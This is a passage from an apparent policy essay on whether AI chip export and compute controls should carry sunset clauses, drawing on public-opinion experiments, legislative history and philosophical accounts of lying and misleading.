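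Some of the Americans may have missed the line about expiry. On average, the Americans judged only 3.2 of five statements about the app correctly, even though they could look back at the article, and 31% wrongly believed that the app would name infected people. Others may have assumed that a pandemic app would end with the pandemic, whether or not the article mentioned it. The result suggests that an expiry clause wins little support when it is mentioned only among other details, but it doesn't prove that Americans are indifferent to end dates.

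The largest experiment found that a time limit reduced acceptance. Chmel, Marques and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Versus Security in Trying Times*, asked 16,250 people across 60 Russian regions about a digital system that would track the location of every Russian. In half of the versions of the question, the government would introduce the system "temporarily". Some versions gave its purpose as preventing terrorist attacks, some as containing a disease like COVID-19, and some gave no purpose. People rated, on a seven-point scale, whether the system was necessary even if some believed it violated human rights.

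The word "temporarily" lowered support whatever the purpose, though Chmel and colleagues had expected it to raise support. Some respondents may have thought that a system the government could soon do without wasn't necessary. Others may not have believed the promise, which came with no date or condition for holding the government to it. The effect may also be small, since a sample this large can detect slight differences. But the experiment is strong evidence that people don't always prefer a power described as temporary.

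### Would an end date help a bill to pass?

Phone apps are very different from legislation, which Underhill and Ayres (2022) studied more directly in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*. In the autumn of 2019, they asked 1,639 American adults about proposed health laws. Each person read about one law on drug overdoses or on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Some laws were liberal, such as one legalising supervised sites for injecting drugs, some were conservative, such as one increasing the penalties for possessing drugs, and the rest were neutral. A third of the participants read that the law had no end date, a third that it would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it, and a third that it would expire after five years unless the health department certified that it had worked.

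Neither kind of sunset raised overall support. An end date made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws and more likely to think that the sponsors meant well, but it didn't make conservatives more willing to accept liberal laws. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect, because only one side makes a concession. They point out that the experiment was too small to study each group reliably, and that they didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Chip controls have sponsors in both parties, so even a real difference between liberals and conservatives would be weak evidence of how a sunset would affect support for them.

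| Study | People | Time limit | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewandowsky and colleagues | 3,256 responses in Britain | Data deleted after six months, offered only to people who had refused | Rose from about 65–70% to over 75% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,883 smartphone owners in the United States | App expires after the pandemic or once there is a vaccine | No significant effect |
| Chmel and colleagues | 16,250 people in Russia | The word "temporarily" | Fell |
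| Underhill and Ayres | 1,639 adults in the United States | Law expires after five years unless Congress renews it or officials certify it | No overall effect; liberals warmed to conservative laws |

There is fairly good evidence that a time limit alone does not make the public more willing to accept an intrusive measure, although the studies were not about AI. None of the three experiments that assigned the time limit at random found an overall increase in acceptance. The British survey did find one, but its design ruled out any other result.

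Legislators may respond differently. Underhill and Ayres describe a study by Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel of 1,025 randomly chosen bills from the US Congress of 2007 to 2009. About 31% of the bills had a time limit of some kind, and 13% of those became law, compared with 5% of the permanent ones. Using a model in which they assume that a time limit makes a bill easier to enact, Fagan and Bilgel estimate that it raises a bill's chance of passing by about 60% on average. The raw comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because bills to renew existing programmes often have end dates and would tend to pass anyway.

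The two findings are compatible, because a bill's sponsors need to win over only a few doubtful members. Suppose a chip bill has 214 supporters in the House, four short of a majority. If adding an end date won over eight opponents and lost three supporters, the bill would pass with 219 votes, even though the average opinion of the 435 members had hardly changed. A survey of the public would probably miss an effect of that size. So the case for an end date in a national chip law depends more on votes in the legislature than on public opinion.

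### Trying a control before voting on it

People may also judge a control differently once they have lived with it. In a trial from 3 January to 31 July 2006, Stockholm charged drivers to enter and leave the city centre. Most residents opposed the idea beforehand, but the city introduced it because the Green Party demanded it in return for supporting the national government. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, then rose again when the charge stopped. In September, 51% of the city's voters voted for the charge and 46% against. Most surrounding municipalities that held their own votes opposed it. The charge returned permanently in August 2007.

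The end date let Stockholm's politicians start the congestion charge without residents' consent and gave residents a chance to change their minds. Two British cities held votes before trying a charge, and both rejected it, with 74% against in Edinburgh in 2005 and 79% against in Greater Manchester in 2008. But the cities differed in many ways, and experience doesn't always persuade people. The Swedish city of Gothenburg introduced a charge in 2013 without a trial. The following year 57% of voters opposed it, and the city's politicians kept it anyway.

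Stockholm's drivers could see the results of the congestion charge within weeks, and when it stopped, they could compare the streets with and without it. Location checks on exported chips could have a similar trial. The Commerce Department could count how many chips failed to answer, investigate a sample, and report how many had gone to smugglers and what the checks had cost. A cap on training compute would be much less suited to a trial, because its benefits might never be visible, and lifting it for a year to make a comparison could let a developer train the model it was meant to stop.

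### Concessions that did more than a time limit

In the British survey, acceptance rose above 85% when the researchers added a right to opt out to the six-month limit. Respondents in the American experiment preferred keeping data on people's own phones. In experiments in four European countries, Ziller and Helbling (2021), in *Public Support for State Surveillance*, found that support for far-reaching surveillance, including facial recognition, rose further when it was targeted.

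Two of these concessions would work for chips. A government could apply controls only to the few most powerful products, as most proposals already do. It could also choose a mechanism that reveals as little as possible. For example, a delay-based location check can show that a chip is not in China without revealing its exact position or the data it processes. An opt-out would not work against smuggling, because smugglers would opt out.

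Lewandowsky and colleagues found that trust in the government's intentions and in its ability to protect privacy predicted acceptance of tracking far better than anything else they measured, including fear of the virus. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people judge a power largely by who will hold it. A sunset does little to reassure people who distrust the government, because the same government may decide whether to renew the power.

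Initial acceptance can also fade. In March 2020, 68% of the Germans surveyed by Kozyreva and colleagues thought it acceptable for the government to see people's medical records to limit the spread of COVID-19. By November only 35% did, although infections were rising again. Acceptance of collecting location data also fell steadily. If people react the same way to a serious AI accident, a government might be able to introduce strict chip controls straight afterwards without offering an end date. People could then demand one a few months later, when their initial fear had passed.

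### What companies have objected to

The views of the companies and governments involved matter more than those of the general public, who are not being asked to buy AI chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* described the dispute over the Chip Security Act in 2025, which began with whether chips were being diverted at all. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that year that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", while a Financial Times investigation found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had secretly reached China in three months. Huang later changed his position, telling a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that computers with Nvidia chips were probably being smuggled, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

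The Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, which represent technology companies, wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2025. They called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome", warned that it might cost too much without achieving its aims, and asked for a full feasibility review before Congress legislated. Others said the bill's original 180-day deadline was unrealistic, because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years.

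The direct costs of location checks look small compared with the chip trade. Transformer reports estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group that has studied the checks. IAPS thinks the firmware update might cost less than $1 million, and that the checks would need 100 to 500 trusted servers at about $25,000 a year each. That comes to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers, which the US government could easily pay itself. The real cost might be lower, because the developers used Google's existing cloud servers in a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, who also helped design flexHEG, says Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary encryption key. His institute funds Transformer's publisher, but anybody can check his claim against Nvidia's documentation.

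Nvidia could lose far more in sales than it would spend on servers. It worries that foreign customers will stop trusting its chips if they suspect that the US government can monitor or disable the chips. After Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips in 2025, Nvidia said that the chips had no kill switches or backdoors and argued that both were a bad idea. Location checks need neither, but Nvidia treats all such measures as threats to its customers' trust. That objection is much stronger against flexHEG, which would stop a chip from working if its owner failed to install the latest rules.

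### What governments have objected to

China's stated concern is security. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. An end date on an American tracking law wouldn't remove that concern, because anyone who could access the chip remotely might still be able to after the law lapsed. Chinese officials would need to inspect the firmware themselves, or have some way to stop Washington from changing it unilaterally. They may also have wanted to push Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers, in which case no American concession would have satisfied them.

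Governments friendly to the United States have complained about their access to chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited how many advanced chips some members of the European Union, such as Poland, could buy, while leaving others, such as Germany, without a limit. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected publicly, saying that all members should be able to buy American chips without restriction. A sunset clause would have shortened the unequal treatment, but the commissioners asked for equal access.

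Critics of the Chip Security Act also predict that foreign governments will switch from tracked American chips to those of Chinese companies such as Huawei. This prediction comes from the critics, some of whom want to defeat the bill, and not from the governments themselves. In 2025 Huawei was still far behind in both chip quality and production capacity, so a buyer who wanted the best hardware had little choice. A threat to switch will become more believable if that gap closes.

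### What would answer each objection?

| Objection | Who has raised it | What could answer it | Would an end date help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking costs too much | Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet | Public money | Slightly, by limiting the total |
| Nobody has shown that tracking is feasible | The same groups | A trial or technical review | Only if the first term really is a trial |
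| The deadline is too short | Critics of the 2025 bill | A later start | No |
| Foreign customers will lose trust | Nvidia | A narrow mechanism that buyers can inspect | Probably not |
| Chips may contain backdoors | Chinese authorities | Inspection, and a check on who can change the firmware | No, if the mechanism stays in the chip |
| Some allies can buy fewer chips than others | Two European commissioners | Equal access | Partly, by shortening the unequal treatment |

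None of the objections that Transformer reports concerns an end date. One article can't show how often companies raise the subject, especially in private, but the later history of the Chip Security Act fits the pattern. The concessions added by June 2026, such as the waiver and the clause on kill switches, address objections that companies had already made publicly.

Arguments about timing are more often about when controls should start. Rehman, a blogger who supports tracking, complained in November 2026 that advanced AI might arrive before some of the bill's deadlines. Rehman also wanted random inspections, since owners could move smuggled chips before a scheduled visit. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment was worried that political will would run out before any legal deadline. He told Transformer that location checks make sense only while the US government wants to restrict China's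 access to chips, which might not be for much longer.

Support for controls also tends to follow commercial interest. Anthropic, which trains AI models and competes with Chinese developers, urged the US government in April 2025 to strengthen its chip export controls and spend more on enforcing them. Such a company loses little when chip sales to China are restricted, so it has no obvious reason to ask for an end date.

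### Why companies might not ask for an end date

Chip makers have a practical reason to care more about other concessions than about a time limit. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia buys $100 million of Nvidia chips a year. It switches to Huawei because of a two-year tracking requirement, and its engineers rewrite their software for the new chips. Switching back would be expensive, so the company stays with Huawei for six years. Nvidia loses $600 million in sales to a control that lasted two years. If Nvidia expects losses like this, it will value a promise to end the control in 2029 much less than a mechanism that its customers don't mind.

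Asking for an end date can also be a bad tactic. A trade association that hopes to defeat a bill would weaken its position by proposing a five-year version, since it would seem to accept those five years. It is more likely to ask for a sunset late in the negotiations, once it expects the bill to pass. The companies might therefore value an end date if Congress offered one, even though they haven't asked for it.

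For states, the reason may be that nobody has asked for their consent. The United States can ban chip sales to China without China's agreement, so the two governments have not needed to bargain over how long the ban will last. The duration of nuclear limits became an issue when negotiators asked states such as Iran to bind themselves. Duration would probably become an issue for chips too if the United States and China negotiated a treaty that restricted both.

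### Hypothetical answers and bargaining positions

Surveys tend to overstate how many people will accept a measure, because saying yes commits them to nothing. In Germany, 36% to 41% of the people surveyed had downloaded the real tracing app, well below the share who had accepted the hypothetical schemes. Companies have an incentive to understate what they could accept, because the more impossible they make a requirement sound, the more likely Congress is to weaken it. For example, Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia privately accepted that it could do the tracking. Nvidia's representatives never put this in writing, and the company didn't respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America. Foster cosponsored the bill, so he also has an interest in making the tracking sound feasible.

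A company's published objections show which arguments it expects to persuade legislators, but they are a poor guide to the terms it would eventually accept. Surveys are also limited because respondents can only accept or reject the scheme described to them, whereas Nvidia or the Chinese government can negotiate for different terms.

Real choices would be better evidence than either. The Commerce Department could offer foreign buyers two versions of the same export licence. One would require location checks for as long as the chip runs. The other would end the checks after three years but require more inspections of the buyer's data centre until then. If most buyers chose the second, the department would know that they valued an end date enough to accept the extra inspections. It could then vary the number of inspections to find out how many more they would accept. A buyer who planned to replace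 the chips within three years would have little reason to choose the end date, so the department would also learn which owners care about duration.

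## Whether calling controls temporary misleads people

A licence with three years of location checks is a better offer than one with permanent checks only if the checks stop after three years. If the officials who set the end date expect to extend it, they know that a buyer who accepts because of that date will get something different from what it thought it was accepting. Whether they have lied, misled the buyer or behaved fairly depends on what they meant by "temporary" and what they led the buyer to believe.

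### Four meanings of "temporary"

An official who calls a rule temporary may be promising to end it, predicting that it will end, describing its legal text or expressing a hope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the hearer to believe. By this definition, an official who expects a rule to end in five years has not lied by calling it temporary, even if it lasts for fifty.

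A statement the speaker believes is true cannot be a lie under this definition, but it can still deceive. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers, truthfully, that Valentino has had glandular fever for two weeks. She doesn't mention that she went on a date with him the night before.

Promises need a different test, because they concern what the speaker will do. Marsili (2016), in *Lying by Promising*, concludes that a promise is a lie if the speaker doesn't intend to keep it or believes that he won't. By this strict test, an official who sincerely wants to end a chip rule but believes the government will renew it would be lying if he promised to end it.

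Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, is more lenient. People often promise things despite good evidence that they may fail, as when a smoker promises to quit. Marušić argues that this can be rational when keeping the promise is up to the person who makes it. A president who can withdraw a chip rule could use this argument to defend a promise that the rule is temporary. An official who drafts the rule could not, because a future minister or legislature will decide whether to renew it.

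The official could promise only to try to end the rule, but *Promising to Try* (2015) describes a dilemma Marušić sees in such promises. If trying includes resisting the temptation to renew the rule, the official is still promising against the evidence. If it doesn't, the promise commits the official to too little.

| Meaning | False or insincere | True but misleading | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise: "We will end the rule in 2031" | The speaker intends to renew it, or believes the government will | The speaker plans to replace it with a similar rule and doesn't mention this | The speaker has the power to end it and means to |
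| Forecast: "We expect the rule to end in 2031" | The speaker expects renewal | The speaker says instead that most such rules change within five years, knowing that the changes are usually amendments | The speaker has checked what happened to similar rules and gives the odds |
| Legal description: "The rule expires in 2031 unless renewed" | The text has no expiry date | Hearers will take it to mean that the rule will probably end, and the speaker expects renewal | The speaker adds that renewal is likely |
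| Hope: "We hope to need the rule for only five years" | The speaker wants to keep it | The speaker thinks the hope has almost no chance | The hearers know the odds |

In March 2011, a British minister called a set of controls temporary without misleading her audience. Baroness Neville-Jones asked the House of Lords to renew control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, until the end of that year. She called this "a limited and temporary renewal" and said that the government would repeal the orders and replace them with another system, according to Hansard's *Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005* (2011), the official record of Parliament. The peers therefore knew when the orders would end and that other restrictions would follow. The government replaced the orders in late 2011.

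### Three announcements of one rule

Suppose a government requires powerful AI chips to run firmware that reports their location and blocks training runs above a limit. The rule starts in January 2027 and ends on 31 December 2031 unless the legislature renews it for another five years. The official who drafted the rule thinks each renewal is 90% likely, and so expects the rule to last fifty years on average.

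The foreign minister tells a partner state, "We will lift the limit on your data centres at the end of 2031." If the minister has read the drafter's estimate and believes it, this is a lie by Marsili's test. If the drafter kept the estimate from the minister, the minister is sincere and the drafter is responsible for the deception, despite never having spoken to the partner state. Foreign governments therefore can't rely on the sincerity of the officials they meet. They could ask for a clause that makes renewal depend on their consent, and if they were refused, they would learn a good deal about how firm the end date was.

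The drafter tells a chip maker's engineers, "We expect you to need this firmware for one or two generations of chips." This is a lie about what the drafter expects, even if the rule happens to end on time. The engineers might choose a cheap, short-lived design because of it. A press officer who repeats the forecast without checking it isn't lying, but is making what Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, would call a negligent falsehood, a false claim by somebody who took too little care to find out whether it was true. Saul's example is a public health official who tells a press conference that COVID-19 rates are falling because he remembers hearing so. A bartender who said the same to a friend might not be negligent, because people don't rely on bartenders for health statistics.

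The ministry's website tells chip owners, "The rule expires on 31 December 2031 unless the legislature renews it." This statement is true, but it is deliberately misleading if the drafter worded it so that owners would expect the rule to end. If the drafter never considered how owners would read it, Saul would call it negligent misleading. An official misleads in the same way by truthfully reporting a fall in confirmed infections while forgetting that a shortage of tests caused it.

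The owner loses least from this, since a company that buys chips in January 2027 and scraps them after six years would have to follow the rule for only one extra year. But the notice also leaves out the hardware, which could still enforce a new rule after this one expires. An owner who thought "expires" also applied to the mechanism in the chips would be wrong whatever the legislature did.

Even a careful announcement can mislead people if a trade magazine reports the end date but leaves out the warning that the controls may be renewed. Saul thinks experts must sometimes step in when others misuse their words. Walter Mebane, who studies election fraud, wrote in 2006 that a statistical test based on the digits in vote counts was worth taking seriously. After the 2020 US presidential election, conspiracy theorists applied a version of the test to counts it doesn't suit, and Mebane quickly published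 a paper explaining the mistake. A ministry that saw companies planning as if the controls were certain to end in 2031 would have a similar duty to correct them.

### Does it matter whether the officials lied?

Many people think it is better to mislead than to lie. Saul (2012) argues in *Just go ahead and lie* that someone who feels a need to deceive might usually as well lie. *Better Lie* goes further, arguing that misleading is generally worse because it exploits the hearer's willingness to work out what the speaker must have meant. Sam Berstler, by contrast, argues that liars treat their whole linguistic community unfairly and misleaders don't. Viebahn replies that some lies aren't unfair in this way and that fairness isn't the only difference that matters.

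Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, considers the whole debate misconceived. Barber accepts Saul's point that deceiving with careful words rather than false ones makes little moral difference, like killing with a dagger rather than a gun. For Barber, the things that matter are the attempt to deceive and any dishonesty in what speakers express, including what they express without saying it.

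This applies well to official announcements. A minister who calls a rule temporary to reassure people usually conveys that it will probably end, even if the text only allows for that possibility. A company that buys chips because of that impression makes the same decision it would have made if the minister had lied, and the ministry can't excuse this by pointing out that its website quoted the law correctly.

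### The case for candour

Consent is defective if it rests on a false expectation that the other side knew about and encouraged. A company that buys chips because it wrongly thinks prices are about to rise can't blame the seller for its own mistake. The expectation must also have affected the decision, so an owner who would have accepted a permanent control has lost nothing by hearing it called temporary. But an owner who accepted only because renewal seemed unlikely never agreed to the control the drafter had in mind.

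One test is whether the drafter would be willing to show the owner the 90% estimate before the owner signed. Immanuel Kant proposed a similar test in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it could succeed only while its principle stayed secret. If the drafter's principle were to call the rule temporary so that reluctant owners accept it, and then to renew it regardless, those owners would refuse once the drafter announced it.

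Kant added that passing the test doesn't make an action right, because a ruler with enough power doesn't need to hide anything. The United States could openly declare its chip export ban permanent, and China could not stop it. The declaration would pass Kant's test, but the ban could still be unjust. The test is most useful when a government needs somebody's agreement, as with a treaty.

John Rawls set a more demanding standard. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he required that the principles governing a society's main institutions be publicly known, and in *Political Liberalism* (1993) he extended this to the general beliefs that support those principles. Rawls was writing about constitutions and economic systems, so applying his standard to one chip rule stretches it. But his reasoning still applies, because people can't judge an institution fairly if they misunderstand how it works. By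 this standard, the government should publish its estimate even if doing so wouldn't change any owner's mind.

In *Chaos and Rules*, the legal scholar Oren Gross (2003) proposes that officials who think they must break the law in a grave emergency should do so openly and take the consequences. Gross starts from three claims: emergencies call for extraordinary measures, constitutional arguments have done little to restrain governments during them, and the measures tend to spread into ordinary law afterwards. Under the proposal, the public decides whether to approve of what the officials did. It might re-elect them or pass a law protecting them from prosecution, or it might force them to resign and put them on trial. Because officials can't be sure of approval, they have a reason to break the law only when they think it really necessary.

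A chip rule made under a statute is legal, so nobody would have to approve a breach of the law. Only Gross's point about responsibility applies to such a rule. Once people know what officials have done in their name, they have to take a position, and even doing nothing becomes a choice. Voters who believe a control will soon end can put off that choice.

Gross's argument supports candour better than it supports a permanent authority. Gross most fears that people will get used to emergency powers and stop questioning them, and a permanent chip law could have the same effect however honestly the government described it. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, also doubts that openness is a sufficient safeguard. Ackerman warns that officials who treat breaking the law as a virtue might stir up panic to win approval and then create a permanent system of arbitrary rule.

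### Would anybody be fooled?

Chip makers, cloud companies and foreign ministries employ lawyers who know how often governments renew temporary powers. If they all discount the word "temporary", perhaps it misleads nobody. But a false statement that nobody believes can still be a lie, unless the speaker and listener both understand it to mean something else. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a servant who tells a visitor "Madam is not at home" isn't lying if both understand this as a polite way to say that the visit is inconvenient.

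An official who uses an expiry date to win support for controls can't also claim that nobody takes the date seriously. If everyone expects routine renewal, the date loses most of its power to persuade. It still has some value to experts who see the renewal vote as a chance to bargain for better rules, and an official who offers it on that basis is being fair.

The experts may also want the date to persuade somebody else. A foreign minister who expects renewal might still ask another minister for a five-year term to get the agreement through parliament. The encyclopedia describes two criminals who know that the FBI is tapping their phone and discuss a false delivery time to mislead the agents. On the traditional definition, the criminals aren't lying to the agents, because they aren't addressing them. In the same way, the two ministers would together deceive members of parliament without lying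 to them.

A better defence of the end date is that it gives owners a real chance of release. The drafter estimates that the rule has a 10% chance of ending after five years, in 2031, and a 34% chance of ending within twenty. An owner might reasonably prefer that to a rule with no end date. But the drafter shouldn't say the rule will end in 2031 when the estimated chance of that is only 10%.

Calling a control "permanent" can mislead people too. They may think it can't be repealed, although any legislature can repeal an ordinary law. They may also assume it will keep working, when better algorithms could make a fixed limit on training compute useless within a few years. An official who expects the limit to become useless and still promises permanent protection is misleading the public about safety, which may be worse than misleading a company about its costs. It would be more accurate to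 say that the control has no planned end.

A fair announcement of the five-year rule might read: "The rule expires at the end of 2031 unless the legislature renews it. We expect to ask for renewal and think the legislature will probably agree. If it doesn't, your chips will still be able to enforce a new rule." Some owners would refuse to buy on those terms. Candour is hardest to defend when it loses the owners' consent to a control that would have prevented a catastrophe. Most people think some lies are justified, such as lying to the Gestapo about where a Jewish family is hiding.

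The comparison fails in two ways. The Gestapo had no right to know where the family was, whereas chip owners and states have a legitimate interest in the terms they accept. And a lie to the Gestapo had to work only once, while a chip control needs cooperation for years, through new treaties and generations of chips. Owners would discover the deception at the first routine renewal, when the government might need their help most. A drafter certain of an imminent catastrophe might still decide to deceive them, but should first consider imposing the control openly, without asking for consent.

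### Is a permanent authority more accountable?

Supporters of a permanent authority expect that dropping the end date would turn attention to how officials use the power. Britain's terrorism laws are a good test, because Parliament kept them temporary for 26 years and then made them permanent in 2000. Anderson (2014) reports in *The Independent Review of Terrorism Laws* that the renewal debates never led to repeal. Lord Jellicoe, a former minister who reviewed the laws in 1983, complained that the debates were perfunctory and that the word "temporary" "rings increasingly hollow as the years go by".

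The debates did produce one lasting safeguard. In the renewal debate of March 1977, the Home Secretary, Merlyn Rees, spoke of the need to reassure people concerned about civil liberties. Later that year the government commissioned an outsider to review how effective the powers were and how they affected people's liberties. From 1984 the reviews were annual. The reviewer is independent of the government, can read secret files and talk to the intelligence services, and publishes the results. Ministers therefore can't dismiss the reviewer's criticism by saying the critic hasn't seen the evidence.

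When Parliament made the laws permanent, it kept the yearly review that temporary laws had created. Some members thought the review was more necessary without a renewal vote. The US export control law of 2018 instead dropped a yearly report and testimony along with the end date. Permanence itself doesn't explain either result, because legislators have to write the checks into the permanent law.

Governments can also cut back permanent powers. Between 2010 and 2012, Britain halved the time police could hold terrorism suspects without charge, from 28 days to 14, and replaced control orders with milder measures. It also repealed a power to stop and search people without suspicion, which police had used more than 250,000 times in the year to March 2009. Anderson attributes the changes partly to European court rulings but mainly to promises the two governing parties had made to voters. He was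 the reviewer at the time, which makes it more believable that reviewers were not the main cause.

Chip controls would put less pressure on politicians than a power used to stop people in the street hundreds of thousands of times, because they would directly affect fewer voters. American courts also have little say over export control decisions. If the controls had no expiry date, something else would have to force a review, and a reviewer's report can be easy to ignore. The British Home Office took nine months to send a nine-page reply to a 140-page report that Anderson published in June 2012. Australia's equivalent reviewer saw "no apparent response" to any of 21 recommendations, and in March 2014 the government introduced a bill to abolish the post.

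A law could make a chip reviewer harder to ignore. It could give the reviewer access to the firmware and to intelligence on smuggling, require the government to reply to recommendations within two months, and make the legislature vote on any that the government rejects. The vote matters most, because without it the government could reply without changing anything.

Legislatures can also renew temporary powers with little scrutiny. Molloy, in *COVID-19, Emergency Legislation, and Sunset Clauses*, gives three British examples. In 2003, only four members of the House of Lords, including the minister, spoke on renewing the power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely. Thirteen members of the House of Commons attended the first debate on renewing control orders in 2006. A parliamentary committee spent 32 minutes considering another five-year term for the measures that replaced control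 orders.

Even when a vote is hurried, ministers have to defend the power in public, and organised opponents can make use of the vote. But legislators learn very little from it, and ministers can later claim that Parliament approved. Molloy (2021), in *Approach with Caution*, argues that without effective review, sunset clauses can help emergency powers become normal. Berman takes a similar view of American counterterrorism laws.

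The indefinite detention that four peers debated in 2003 ended because judges ruled against it in 2004. The government replaced it with control orders and later with milder measures. Each power was temporary, but some restriction on unconvicted suspects remained throughout. The same could happen to chip owners if a cap on training expired and a licensing system replaced it.

### Designs that would make the word true

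The simplest design is an absolute limit. In emergencies, ancient Rome appointed dictators for six-month terms that could not be renewed. Ackerman reports that Rome named about ninety of them over three centuries and that none overstayed. Scotland's emergency coronavirus law of 2020 was to last six months, and ministers could ask for at most two six-month extensions. But a legislature can override its own limit by passing another law, as the Scottish Parliament did in 2021 when it extended many of the measures beyond 18 months.

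**Rising majorities.** Ackerman's own design for detaining suspects after a terrorist attack makes renewal progressively harder. The executive could act alone for a week or two, and a simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for two or three months. The next two-month extension would need 60%, the one after that 70%, and every later renewal 80%. Ackerman expects this to make the powers milder as well as shorter-lived, because a president who will soon need opposition votes has a reason to use them carefully. It would also help hesitant legislators, who could vote for the emergency twice to show they took the threat seriously and then vote to end it.

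Chip rules would need longer terms. Suppose a rule passed by a simple majority lasts five years, and renewing it for another five takes 60% of the votes cast the first time and 70% the second. The 2018 and 2024 renewals of Section 702, the American surveillance power, won between 61% and 66% in each house. A chip rule with similar support would survive its first renewal and fail its second, so its drafter could honestly tell chip owners to expect it to end after ten years.

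A minority could end a control that was still needed. Once renewal required 80% of the vote, 21 of 100 senators could block it, and a chip company would find it much easier to win over 21 senators than 51. Ackerman designed the system for occasional attacks and accepts that it would not cope with constant ones. If the danger from AI is constant, the rising majorities would end the control even though AI had become no safer. A government that wanted to keep the control could also get around the voting rule. A simple majority can change an ordinary law, so the rule would have to be in the constitution, and even then a president might use a different emergency power to continue the restrictions.

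A rule could give inspectors narrower powers at each renewal. In its first term, it might let them read records of what a chip had been used for. After one renewal they could see only how much computing the chip had done, and after two, only its location. Owners would know that each renewal reduced the burden, even if the rule never ended.

Requiring controls to narrow over time would suit those whose main drawback is intrusion, but a compute limit loosened this way would quickly become useless. If the cap rose tenfold after five years, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, developers could build systems that would originally have needed about 2,400 times the first cap. Officials could get around the requirement by first asking for more power than they need, so that the narrowed version gives them what they wanted. They could also let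 the rule lapse and propose the original version again under a new name. A law could prevent this by counting any similar rule as a renewal, but somebody would have to judge which rules were similar.

The law could name the conditions for ending a control and appoint an independent panel to decide whether they had been met. For a chip tracking rule, the panel could check whether smuggling had stayed below a stated level for two years. For a ban on superintelligence, it would need a safety test that doesn't yet exist. The law would also have to say whether a control continues if the panel can't decide. If it continues, it could become permanent in practice, but if it ends, a dangerous technology would be released just because the panel was unsure.

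Whoever appoints the panel, pays for it or controls its evidence could defeat this design. Britain's reviewer now comes from a list that an appointments panel draws up, but the government alone decides whether to reappoint them. Long, non-renewable terms would reduce the government's influence. For a treaty, each side could name some of the members and a neutral body could name the rest.

Independent reviewers can also reach conclusions that neither side likes. John Rowe, the British reviewer until 2001, defended orders that banned suspects from parts of the United Kingdom even after a new Home Secretary said he was inclined to let them lapse. An owner who assumes that independent experts will favour release may be disappointed.

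Britain has used a version of permanent authority with temporary rules to restrict individual terrorism suspects. Lord Carlile, who reviewed the laws for most of the 2000s, had read the secret files and still recommended that no control order last more than two years. The government built that limit into the measures that replaced the orders in 2011. As a result, in early 2014 it had to lift all restrictions on two men who the Home Secretary and the High Court believed had plotted to bring down several transatlantic airliners in 2006, though no court had convicted them of it. Ministers would probably have kept the restrictions without the limit, which is good evidence that it worked, but the case also shows that such a limit can create a security risk.

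A permanent law could let a regulator make chip rules that each last three years. To replace an expiring rule, the regulator would have to publish new evidence that the danger remained and the rule still reduced it. This would prevent a rule from staying in force long after algorithms had made it useless, and the regulator could respond to a new danger without waiting for a new law. But the system would take the regulator a lot of work, and chip makers, who need two or three years for a major design change, would often have to start designing for the next rule before they knew what it was.

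The easiest way to defeat this design would be for the regulator to reissue the same rule with a few new paragraphs of evidence. Courts could prevent that only if the law let owners challenge the evidence. Legislators could also lengthen the terms, as Britain's Parliament did in 2021 when it raised the two-year limit on restrictions to five years.
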